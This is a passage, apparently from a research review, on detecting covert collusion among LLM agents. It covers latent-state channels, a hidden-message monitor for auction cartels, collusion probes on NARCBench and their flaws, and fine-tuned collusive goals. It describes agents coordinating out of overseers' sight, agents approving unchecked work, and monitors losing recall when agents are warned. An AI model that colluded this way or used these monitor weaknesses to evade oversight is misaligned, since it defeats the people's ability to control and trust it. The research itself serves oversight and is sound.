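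Pairs of more similar models did better in all four games. On the main measure, a rise in similarity from 0 to 1 was associated with 88% more correct guesses in the word game, 35% more money in the public-goods game, 30% more in divide-a-dollar and a 4.5% higher score in the beauty contest. The pairs also did four creative tasks, in which the two models pooled ideas and then wrote separately. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct stories, biographies, haiku and holiday ideas, with no clear difference in quality.

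Potter and colleagues checked several other explanations. The trends remained after they adjusted for the gap between the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Similarity also predicted cooperation better than whether the models were identical, came from one family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. With those four factors in the analysis, however, the effect was small, and going from the least to the most similar pair raised the outcome by only 0.06 standard deviations. In the beauty contest, similarity no longer predicted scores once the analysis included the gap between the players' numbers.

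The researchers measured similarity apart from the games, so no link between the players can have produced it. A subgroup of similar models may therefore cooperate better with one another than with the rest without any private channel, and anyone looking for coalitions among agents on different models could mistake this for one. Similarity may also make a real link more effective. In the word game, a hint passes between the players, and a model probably interprets hints better when they come from a model like itself. The association between similarity and cooperation was strongest in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared grasp of words and basic meanings matters most. But they could not assign similarity at random, so something else about the models' training may explain both the similarity and the cooperation.

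### Agents that pass hidden states to one another

Some systems link agents' hidden states by design. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced LatentMAS, in which each agent passes its internal working memory to the next instead of writing a message. This memory is a key-value cache, the numbers a language model stores for the text it has processed and uses to produce the next word. The paper reports higher accuracy than text-based systems, with far fewer generated words.

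Such agents are coupled by construction, so they are useful for testing what hidden-state evidence can show. They also work on the same question, so their states would share much information even without the link. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines one such four-agent system and finds the agents highly redundant with one another. Their hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct, but those of a single agent working alone contain just as much. Much of the dependence between linked agents may therefore come from the model and the task.

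The link may also contribute little to the result. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the transfer between agents left accuracy about the same or better in mathematics and science. The transfer helped with writing code, but text messages helped considerably more. In *LatentLens* (2026), the passed states mainly retain the general field of a question and lose the details. One agent's score for how well the subfield could be identified fell from 47 to 23 over 20 steps of hidden-state reasoning, but rose from 44 to 62 when the agent wrote text. A monitor reading such a channel would identify the agents' general topic more easily than the specific content of their messages.

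One way to check whether agents use the channel is to examine their attention weights, which show how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that exchange both text and hidden states. In the second round, their hidden-state reasoning attends mostly to what the partner sent in the first. *HyLaT* calls this suggestive and notes that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

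Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, got firmer evidence by swapping the caches. In their first task, the sender sees four freshly invented facts that pair nonsense words, and the receiver sees only a four-option question about them. In the second, both agents work on ordinary benchmark questions, which the receiver could answer alone. The researchers gave the receiver either the right cache, one from a different example, or one filled with zeros. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with medical exam questions as the benchmark:

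| Cache the receiver got | Private facts: correct | Medical questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the right example | 100% | 75.2% |
| From a different example | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | about 60% |

In the private-facts task, the receiver uses the content of the cache. When given the cache from another example, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of its answers matched what the other example's facts implied. On the medical questions, the receiver needs a well-formed cache, but it doesn't have to be the right one. Replacing the cache with random numbers of the same average and spread reduced the score to zero. The agents are therefore causally linked in both tasks, but the sender's knowledge of the particular case matters only in the first.

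The private-facts task has a working link between agents with different inputs, which the game of Berg and colleagues lacks. The invented words can reach the receiver only through the cache, so any trace of them in its hidden state would have to come from the sender. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, not mutual information, but their task would make a good positive control for a hidden-state statistic. It could also test whether the statistic tracks how much information is transferred. Of two other systems they tried on the same task, one showed no detectable transfer (23% correct with either cache) and the other showed a little (32% with the right cache against 23% with the wrong one). A statistic that gave all three systems the same score would be responding to something other than the transferred information.

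Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, draw the same distinction between what a message encodes and what its receiver uses. With Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, opening the channel lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, the net result of two opposite effects. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message restored 5.17. With Qwen3-8B, both effects changed sign.

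These estimates rest on 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, so their size is uncertain. On the same benchmark, Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems and five random seeds and found that the right cache added 1.52 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger. Both studies suggest that the smaller model uses some of the cache's content, but the better-powered study found a much smaller benefit.

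### A monitor for hidden messages

Agents could collude through a channel of this kind without the collusion appearing in a transcript. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari et al., 2026) tested a monitor for such collusion in simulated auctions, where members of a cartel tried to keep bids low. One member could pass another a hidden-state message that the researchers had optimised beforehand to make the lowest bid more likely. They also told the receiver to expect a private signal and infer the strategic intent from it. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents would develop such a code themselves.

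The monitor combines three scores. The first measures how far the sender's and receiver's hidden states differ from those in ordinary communication. The second compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid with those in a matched run, preferably one in which the message never arrived. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a short list of active features, to check for features that are rare or absent in ordinary communication.

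Kaur and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The combined monitor averaged 0.993 when both agents ran on the same family of models and 0.854 when they did not, but the positive cases behind those averages include cartels that colluded in plain text. In further auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, only hidden-state collusion counted as positive. There, the comparison with a matched run scored 1.00 in every setting, while the two scores based on unusual hidden states reached between 0.50 and 0.67. The perfect score is less secure than it looks because each setting had at most 12 test groups, and the smallest had two.

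The other two scores are probably weak because the monitor's records include the sender's intended message even when the platform withheld it, and a withheld message looks just as unusual as a delivered one. An unusual state can show that a sender prepared a message, but not that the message reached anyone or changed a bid. The matched run shows both, because it provides the receiver's bids without the message for comparison. Kaur and colleagues assume that such a run is available for every bid they check, but the operator of a live market would have to run each decision a second time to produce one.

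## Trained probes for collusion, and what they read

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, in this case whether an agent is colluding. Training it requires examples of collusion, whereas mutual information between hidden states can single out a group of agents without them. Once trained, a probe can score an agent from a single message, while estimating mutual information takes a hundred or more recordings. But a probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples of collusion from the other examples, and that may not be collusion itself.

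### Scoring one agent

Rose and colleagues train a linear probe in four steps:

1. They run groups of agents in which they know who is colluding. They record each agent's hidden state at the end of its public messages, from a layer near the middle of the model.
2. They rescale every number in the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the recordings. Call the result z.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b so that this estimate comes out close to 1 for colluders and close to 0 for honest agents:

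$$p(\text{colluder}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

4. They scale the weights to a length of 1, which gives a direction d. The score of a new agent j is how far its state lies along that direction, s_j = z_j · d.

If a hidden state had only two numbers and d were (0.6, 0.8), an agent at (1.5, 2) would score 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, and one at (−0.5, 0.5) would score 0.1. A hidden state of Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, has 5,120 numbers, while the training set comes from only 36 runs with four agents each. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear rule can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only the scores on new scenarios are informative.

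### From agent scores to a group alarm

The simplest rule raises an alarm when any agent's score passes a threshold. A two-group split instead assumes that the coalition's size is known. In the main experiments of Rose and colleagues, the coalition is two of the four agents, so the rule subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

An operator rarely knows how many agents to look for. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore adapted a scan statistic, a method that statisticians first used to find unusual regions on a map. It compares every possible group of suspects C with all the other agents:

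$$S(C)=\frac{\bar x_C-\bar x_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{|C|}+\dfrac{1}{n-|C|}}}$$

Here x̄_C is the suspects' average score, x̄_rest is everyone else's, |C| is the number of suspects and n is the number of agents. The divisor is needed because an average over fewer agents varies more by chance. The alarm value is the largest S(C), and the group that produces it is the list of suspects.

Suppose the eight purchasing agents score 4.0, 2.2, 2.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.5. There are 254 possible groups of suspects, excluding the empty group and the group of all eight. The best group of any given size consists of the top scorers, so seven calculations are enough, one for each size. Groups of six and seven score lower than those shown.

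| Suspects | Suspects' average | Average of the rest | Gap | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.00 | 0.57 | 3.43 | 3.21 |
| Top 2 | 3.10 | 0.30 | 2.80 | 3.43 |
| Top 3 | 2.73 | −0.04 | 2.77 | 3.80 |
| Top 4 | 2.15 | −0.15 | 2.30 | 3.25 |
| Top 5 | 1.74 | −0.23 | 1.97 | 2.70 |

The scan flags the top three agents. The gap alone would flag only the first, and a split fixed at two colluders would miss the third.

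Rose and colleagues derived much the same statistic from a likelihood ratio. They assumed that scores follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, and that collusion raises every colluder's score by the same unknown amount. The log-likelihood ratio in favour of a coalition C is then S(C)²/(2σ²), provided the suspects score higher than the rest. They also gave a version for an unknown number of colluders, but tested only the split for two colluders.

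### Results on NARCBench

NARCBench, the benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, has three tiers:

- In Core, committees of four choose between two options in 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and auditing. In the collusion version, two members receive a secret instruction to push the worse option, and a private channel in which to plan. In the control version, all four are honest.
- Transfer has six other joint tasks, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, each in six variants.
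- Stego is a card game in which one player secretly signals to another when to bet more. It has 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

The researchers trained their probes on Core alone and applied them unchanged to the other tiers. They first posted the study in April 2026, and the figures here come from its sixth version, dated 24 November. Mohsin and Rahman searched the literature on 29 October, so they were responding to an earlier version.

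Five methods turn the hidden states of a whole group into one alarm value. Besides the highest score and the two-group split, one classifier uses the spread and average of the scores. Another uses all four agents' states, sorted by score. The fifth method is the only one that directly compares agents with one another. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs,

$$S_{\text{align}}=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

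which is high when the agents' states point in similar directions. On Core, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 with every model, on fields left out of training. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the card game and the second is for the Transfer tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.00 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
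| Two-group split | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.65 |
| Spread of scores | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| All agents' states | 1.00 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.62 |
| Pairwise similarity | 1.00 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.72 |

On the card game, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00, but the best method varied by model. Pairwise similarity did best on GPT-OSS-20B, where the two-group split was worse than guessing, and did worst on DeepSeek-R1. An operator has to choose a method before knowing the results, so the best figure for each model is optimistic. The Transfer average for GPT-OSS-20B covers only three tasks, because the other three produced no usable collusion.

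Rose and colleagues suggest that pairwise similarity scores highly because sending and reading a hidden signal changes how agents process the same text. The difference in instructions could also explain the high scores. In the control games all four players have the same kind of instructions, while in the collusive games two of them have special ones. That alone could change how similar the players' states are, even if no signal passed between them. On Transfer, the direction of the change was inconsistent. With Qwen3-32B, similarity scored 0.71 on news writing but 0.28 on a software pipeline, where similarity was higher in the runs that should have had less of it.

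Performance is weaker at a low false-alarm rate. On Transfer with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Mohsin and Rahman reran the benchmark's code on the released hidden states, pooled the Transfer tasks, and found that the best method on each model caught 17% to 23%. They add that at most 36 honest runs are too few to measure a 1% rate. The perfect result on the card game has the same problem, because zero false alarms in 20 honest games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

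Collusion is also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders in a group of eight agents instead of a group of four, the highest score on Qwen3-32B fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on Transfer, though it stayed at 1.00 on the card game.

Transcripts of the card game did contain evidence of the collusion. A monitor running on Qwen3-32B caught only 1 of the 20 collusive games from the text, but Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 20 with no false alarms after seeing examples of card counting. It caught 11 when the examples came from Core instead. The probes trained on Core did better than that, so their advantage was that they needed no examples of the new task.

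### Collusion that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on an environment from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents check each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough of it for a proper check. Sometimes an agent approves the work anyway. Of 480 rounds, 229 counted as collusive.

The classifier on all agents' states scored 0.73 and pairwise similarity 0.64. The other three methods, which rely on the probe's scores alone, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. It is hard to tell whether the probes missed collusion or there was little to find. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent behaved this way, although the researchers' definition requires at least two colluders. They also say that some of the approvals may be poor judgement.

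Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe to episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it scored 0.50. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues, by contrast, found any mention of collusion in only 2 of 229 episodes, but they used different episodes and searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections.

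A further test, modelled on the July attack on Hugging Face, gives little evidence either way. Only four agents in 1,152 runs showed the behaviour the researchers were looking for. The probe was also trained on a different model, so the researchers had to cut the models' internal states to a common length, although the hundredth number in one model's state need not mean the same thing as the hundredth in the other's.

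### Told to collude, or colluding

In NARCBench, every colluder has the instruction to collude in its context and no honest agent does, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction, kept it out of the last prompt before the vote, and gave all four agents the same text in that prompt. They also trained a comparison probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed to do so.

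These precautions are not enough. Each colluder's system prompt, the standing text that defines an agent's role, still contains the instruction, and the model processes that text before it computes the hidden state. The comparison probe had nothing to detect because no honest agent had received the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B, in groups of three to eight, and added agents that resemble colluders in some respect. Some confer in private for an honest purpose. Others receive the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying they have decided against it, and then refuse in the private channel. The main comparison is between 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without it.

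Successful collusion can be detected from the votes alone. A rule that flags a committee whenever any member votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using hidden states. This result is almost circular, since an attempt counts as successful only if every colluder votes for that option. With only the evidence available before the vote, the rule detects nothing, and the scores of two language models that judged the transcripts fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

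Mohsin and Rahman say that Core has this leak. It is unclear whether their criticism still applies to Core in the November version, because Rose and colleagues say in one place that they recorded the Core states during the discussion and in another that they recorded them at the final vote. They did use final-round recordings for Transfer and Stego.

Even before the vote, a probe trained on the new data with the published recipe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. It scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It did little better at separating colluders from agents that conferred honestly (0.60). The probe seems to have learned to detect agents with a secret instruction.

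A second published detector has the same weakness. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, which flags agents whose hidden states differ from those of normal agents, then corrects those states instead of removing the agents. The paper reports more reliable detection than methods that trace text messages through the network. It also reports that removing suspects harms the group's work, with average task completion of 0.83 and 0.78 under two methods that remove them.

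The AcMAS code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step, which compares each message with an average of 100 normal ones. Their version separated colluders well from ordinary honest agents (0.93) but barely from refusers (0.57). At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. Flagging refusers matters less for AcMAS's intended use, because the attacks it was designed to detect arrive through harmful system prompts or injected messages, and an operator would want to know about those even if the agent refused.

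The obvious remedy is to include refusers among the honest training examples. The resulting probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the refusers' prompts contain an extra sentence about their decision, and the probe could be detecting that sentence rather than collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman rescored the same public messages without the instruction or the private messages in the context, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

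The size of that fall varied by task and model. With the instruction removed, the probe still scored 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Removing text also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which might lower the score by itself. But a comparison that removed no text supports the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59% of episodes in which instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of episodes in which the colluders did act.

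### Free choices

The prompt told the refusers that they had chosen to refuse, so they had not really made the choice themselves. Mohsin and Rahman therefore ran 900 more episodes in which the instruction let each agent decide. In these, 1,802 agents joined the scheme and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on the instruction, since every agent received the same one.

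| AUROC | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against those who declined | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The hidden states therefore contain some information about the decision, and the 0.73 shows that removing text leaves something a probe can use. But the agents wrote different messages after deciding, and the probe may be detecting those differences.

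The free-choice probe is a weak monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after the researchers added several kinds of honest agents to its training data. Adding more examples of joiners did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that conferred in private for an honest purpose, so it appears to respond more to agreement with a partner than to intent to harm.

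### Goals trained into the weights

Mohsin and Rahman also made agents that collude without any instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of agents that had colluded, with the instruction to collude deleted, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. They gave both copies the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and the other copy never did.

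The probe trained with refusers separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no fine-tuned agents. It did nearly as well (0.991) on messages written before any member of the coalition had argued for the option in public. So it detects more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman interpret it as mainly detecting that an agent holds a collusive goal it has not refused, whether from a prompt or from training.

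The probe may have reacted to traces of the colluders' style rather than to collusion, since fine-tuning on their replies also teaches that style. The probe was also better at ranking groups than at deciding which to flag. At the threshold set on the original data, it flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% with the unmodified model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms in these tests and caught 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal.

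In a steering test, the researchers erased the direction that the probe found from the colluders' hidden states as the agents wrote, to see whether the model uses it. The success rate fell from 41% to 26%, compared with 43% when they erased a random direction. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. The direction therefore contributes to collusion but is not sufficient for it. The experiment did not test whether the colluders influenced one another, because the researchers edited the coalition's members together. The lower success rate could mean that coordination failed or that each agent pursued its goal less strongly.

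### A goal in each agent, not a link between them

The probe scores each agent from that agent's state alone. In the first version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the probe flagged a deceiver with no partner every time. In the current version, a lone colluder is the hardest case for probes on the middle layers they use, but probes on deeper layers still flag almost every one.

Agents that confer in private for an honest purpose are coupled, but the probe trained with refusers learned to give them low scores. If the probe works as intended, it will not flag harmless coupling but will flag an uncoupled agent that has a harmful goal.

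Suppose a rival supplier plants the same secret instruction in three of the eight purchasing agents, and none of the three knows about the others. All three may score high, and a scan would identify exactly those three, even though the instruction is a common cause and the agents are not coupled. In the committee experiments, the scan identified exactly the coalition's members before the vote, without being given the coalition's size, but Mohsin and Rahman point out that this mostly shows which agents had received the instruction.

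Combining the agents' scores doesn't show whether the agents are linked. In the likelihood model behind the scan, collusion raises each member's average score and the scores are otherwise independent, so the model has no term for a link. Rose and colleagues assume independence for simplicity and say that it will generally not hold. Their linear classifier on all agents' states has a similar limit. Once the agents are in order, its output is a sum of separate contributions from each one, so it can learn that the top two agents both look suspicious, but not that one agent's state changes with the other's.

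A surrogate test could check whether two colluders' scores are linked by shuffling one colluder's scores among runs of the same scenario. If the two agents' scores rose and fell together more closely in the real runs than in the shuffled ones, something within the run must have connected them. The connection could still be the public discussion, which every member reads, so the comparison would also need runs with the private channel closed. Neither study reports such a test.

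### What probes are useful for

A probe that detects harmful goals is useful even if it can't detect links between agents. Operators need one only when they can't find the goal by reading prompts, but this is often the case, for example when an attacker has taken over an agent or slipped text into its input, or when the goal came from fine-tuning. The probe also recognised instructions worded in ways that weren't in its training data. It caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 49% for a word-count classifier applied to the prompts themselves.

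Probes can also detect collusion that leaves little trace in a transcript. In 57% of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier with labels for what each member argued in every round caught none of these attempts, while the probe caught 77%. Much of this lead comes from the probe's access to the instruction, but it is still useful to detect a planted instruction before anyone acts on it. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the probe during the discussion, it caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived.

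As with other hidden-state methods, the operator has to host the models. The operator also has to reset the threshold for each new setting, which requires only honest episodes from the new task. A threshold chosen for 1% false alarms on committees gave 2.5% on code review, and one chosen on code review gave 4.0% on committees. Recall is likely to be lower when agents know about the monitor. A warning alone reduced it from 87% to 71%, though a new threshold recovered much of the loss.

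High scores can also help an investigator decide where to look for coupling. Eight purchasing agents form 28 pairs, and testing every pair by experiment takes a lot of work. If the scan flags three agents, the investigator can test only the three pairs they form. This works only when the members of a coalition share a goal that the probe detects, so an investigator looking for harmless coalitions would still have to test the other pairs.

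## Evidence from interventions

Once a scan has flagged a few agents, an operator can change something about one and watch another to test whether the two are coupled. This is the most direct test, because coupling is a causal link. Berg and colleagues call experimental controls essential for interpreting a group of dependent hidden states as a coalition.

The change should be random. Suppose the operator tosses a coin each week and makes purchasing agent 1 buy on heads and reject on tails. The coin has no connection with the trade report, the shared model or anything else that acts on both agents, so if agent 2's decisions follow the coin, the effect must have travelled through agent 1. In the earlier example of a shared report and a copying agent, agent 2's decisions would be unrelated to the coin if it followed the report. If it copied agent 1, it would buy in 82% of weeks after heads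 and 18% after tails, so the coin and its decisions would share 0.32 bits of information.

A strong link can be detected in few trials. Over 20 weeks with ten heads and ten tails, a copying agent would typically buy about eight times after heads and twice after tails. An unlinked agent that also bought ten times would split its purchases at least that unevenly about 2% of the time.

A negative result is evidence only against coupling through the route that the operator disturbed. For example, forcing agent 1's purchases doesn't change the private messages it sends, and agent 2 might ignore the purchases and follow the messages.

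### Influence between trained agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this kind of influence. They wanted agents to learn to coordinate, so they rewarded each agent for affecting what the others did. If a_k is agent k's action, a_j is agent j's action and s_j is the situation as agent j sees it, the influence of agent k is

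$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k}p(a_j\mid\tilde a_k,s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k\mid s_j)\Big]$$

The first distribution gives agent j's action probabilities after the action agent k actually took. The second averages those probabilities over every action agent k might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions p and q, is the sum of p log(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero when the distributions are the same. For the copying agent, the first distribution is 82% and 18% and the second is 50% and 50%, which again gives 0.32 bits. The figures match because the average influence over many situations estimates the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given the situation.

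To use the formula, an investigator has to show agent j an action that agent k never took and record the new probabilities. Everything else must stay the same, including agent j's memory, because earlier events may have shaped both agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues could do this because they had built every model and could store every input. In another version, each agent learned to predict the others' behaviour from their observed actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence. This version needs less access, but an unrecorded common cause could bias the estimates.

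The agents played two games in which they gathered apples. One of the rewarded agents learned to move only when going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could then tell from the movement that there was one, so the agents had a signal even though nobody had given them a communication channel.

In a version with explicit messages, an agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. An investigator who tested ten randomly chosen time steps would find none of these at least a third of the time. The influence also seems to have been mostly benign, since across 100 training set-ups the agents more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

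*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead models agents that seek to maximise control over their own future, and uses no learned approximations. It suggests the same mathematics could measure influence over others, but leaves this for later work.

### Messages that nobody uses

An agent can send informative messages that have no effect on other agents. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where the messages change another agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw the payoff table, exchanged messages and then acted.

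Agents seemed to learn to announce their next action. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The senders' original messages still predicted their next actions about as well as before, even though those messages could no longer affect the other agent.

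| Mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

This happened because the network's action and message outputs shared the same hidden layers. Training had sorted situations in those layers by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output reflected the sorting. The messages also gave the receiver little information that it couldn't work out for itself, since a classifier given the payoffs predicted the other agent's action about as well without the message as with it.

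To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues took 1,000 test games, substituted every possible message and recalculated the receiver's action probabilities. The resulting mutual information score was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Mutual information should have a minimum of zero, but the reported minima (1.386, 1.792 and 2.303) are the natural logarithms of the number of available messages (4, 6 and 10), so the scores seem to include a constant. Subtracting it leaves average scores of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.

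The comparison must be within one situation. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 picks the best reply, which depends on the payoffs. Across many random payoff tables, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so the mutual information between announcement and reply is zero, even though agent 2 relies on every announcement.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adopted the distinction and the causal measure. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) called positive listening a relatively weak demand and added a stricter definition. But *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier predicts an agent's actions from the messages it received. This brings back the old problem, because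 if two agents see the same predator, one agent's message about it will predict the other's escape even if the other never reads the message.

### Cutting or replacing the channel

The simplest way to test a channel is to close it and compare the agents' behaviour with and without it. Lowe and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. An agent that has always received messages may do worse without them, even if they contained nothing useful. When Cheng and colleagues gave linked agents medical questions, a blank cache did far more harm than a cache from a different question.

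It is therefore better to replace a message with a real one from another run. This keeps the message's usual form but breaks its connection to the sender's current situation. A surrogate test does the same with recorded data after the run.

Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, compares language-model agents with and without messages. In the main experiment, five GPT-4o agents with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist, assess gender stereotypes about occupations for ten rounds. Each answer consists of probabilities for five categories. At intervals, an agent receives a message with its own previous answer, the average answer of the others and an instruction on how to weight them, by default about 60 to 40. Liu then calculates the Coupling Amplification Factor (CAF):

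$$\mathrm{CAF}=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{JSD}}_{\text{condition}}}{\overline{\mathrm{JSD}}_{\text{baseline}}},\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\quad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

p is the agent's previous answer, after any blending with the others' answers, and q is its new one. The bars denote averages over agents and rounds, and the baseline comes from three isolated agents. A CAF below 1 means the agents' answers shifted less than in isolation, which Liu interprets as homogenisation.

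| GPT-4o, 30 runs each | Agents | CAF |
|---|---|---|
| Text task, messages | 5 | 0.803 (95% interval 0.740 to 0.873) |
| Text task, no messages | 5 | 0.978 (0.912 to 1.050) |
| Text task, irrelevant Wikipedia text in place of the others' answers | 5 | 1.082 |
| Text task, messages | 3 | 1.143 |
| Image task, messages | 5 | 0.738 |
| Image task, messages | 3 | 1.056 |

Liu calls the effect "representational coupling", but the CAF uses only the probabilities that the agents write down, not their hidden states. A further run used sentence embeddings, which also came from the agents' written output.

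The CAF also compares each agent with its own past rather than with the other agents. Since the message repeats the agent's previous answer, it could make the agent more consistent even if the agent ignored everyone else. Liu acknowledges this and treats the result as an upper bound on social influence, because no run gave agents only their own answer. Some separate evidence suggests that the agents did converge, as the cosine similarity between their answers was above 0.97 with messages and between 0.55 and 0.81 without. A cleaner experiment would keep the agent's own answer and the weights in the message but replace the others' average with one from a different run.

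A CAF near 1 is weak evidence that agents are independent. If messages can push the CAF below 1 in one group and above 1 in another, as the results for three agents suggest, they could also leave it at 1 in a group whose members influence one another. Liu doesn't yet have confidence intervals for these results, so the reversal may not be real.

The CAF was 0.391 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.034 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Liu attributes the DeepSeek figure mainly to the rigid output format, which led agents to copy what they received. This copying is a good reason not to call the effect persuasion, but agents that copy their neighbours' numbers are still coupled to those neighbours.

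Better evidence comes from ten runs in which Liu alternately showed and hid the other agents' answers. The average shift was 0.046 in rounds with those answers and 0.116 in rounds without them, and it rose again as soon as they were hidden. Each group is compared with itself, so differences between groups can't explain the pattern. But if an agent's own answers were shown and hidden along with the others', the runs can't separate the effects of the two.

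*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) uses a different version of the CAF, which measures how far each answer lies from equal probabilities for all categories. For DeepSeek-Chat, this CAF was 0.998 with identical personas and 0.880 with diverse ones. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 1.017 with identical personas. However, every third step of these experiments replaces each agent's distribution with 70% of itself plus 30% of the group average. On average, this mixing can only move distributions closer to equal probabilities, so it can lower the CAF without any response from the agents.

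The same paper reports a CAF of 1.717 for agents that look at images, but the baseline is isolated agents that read text. The difference may therefore come from the images rather than from communication between the agents. In Liu's simulator, an apparent effect of images was an artefact of one module that added noise to the agents' answers. The average CAF for image agents fell from 1.40 to 0.87 when Liu switched that module off.

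Liu proposes a more telling check, varying how much the agents can communicate to see whether the CAF changes too. Nobody has yet reported the result.

### Private facts and recorded partners

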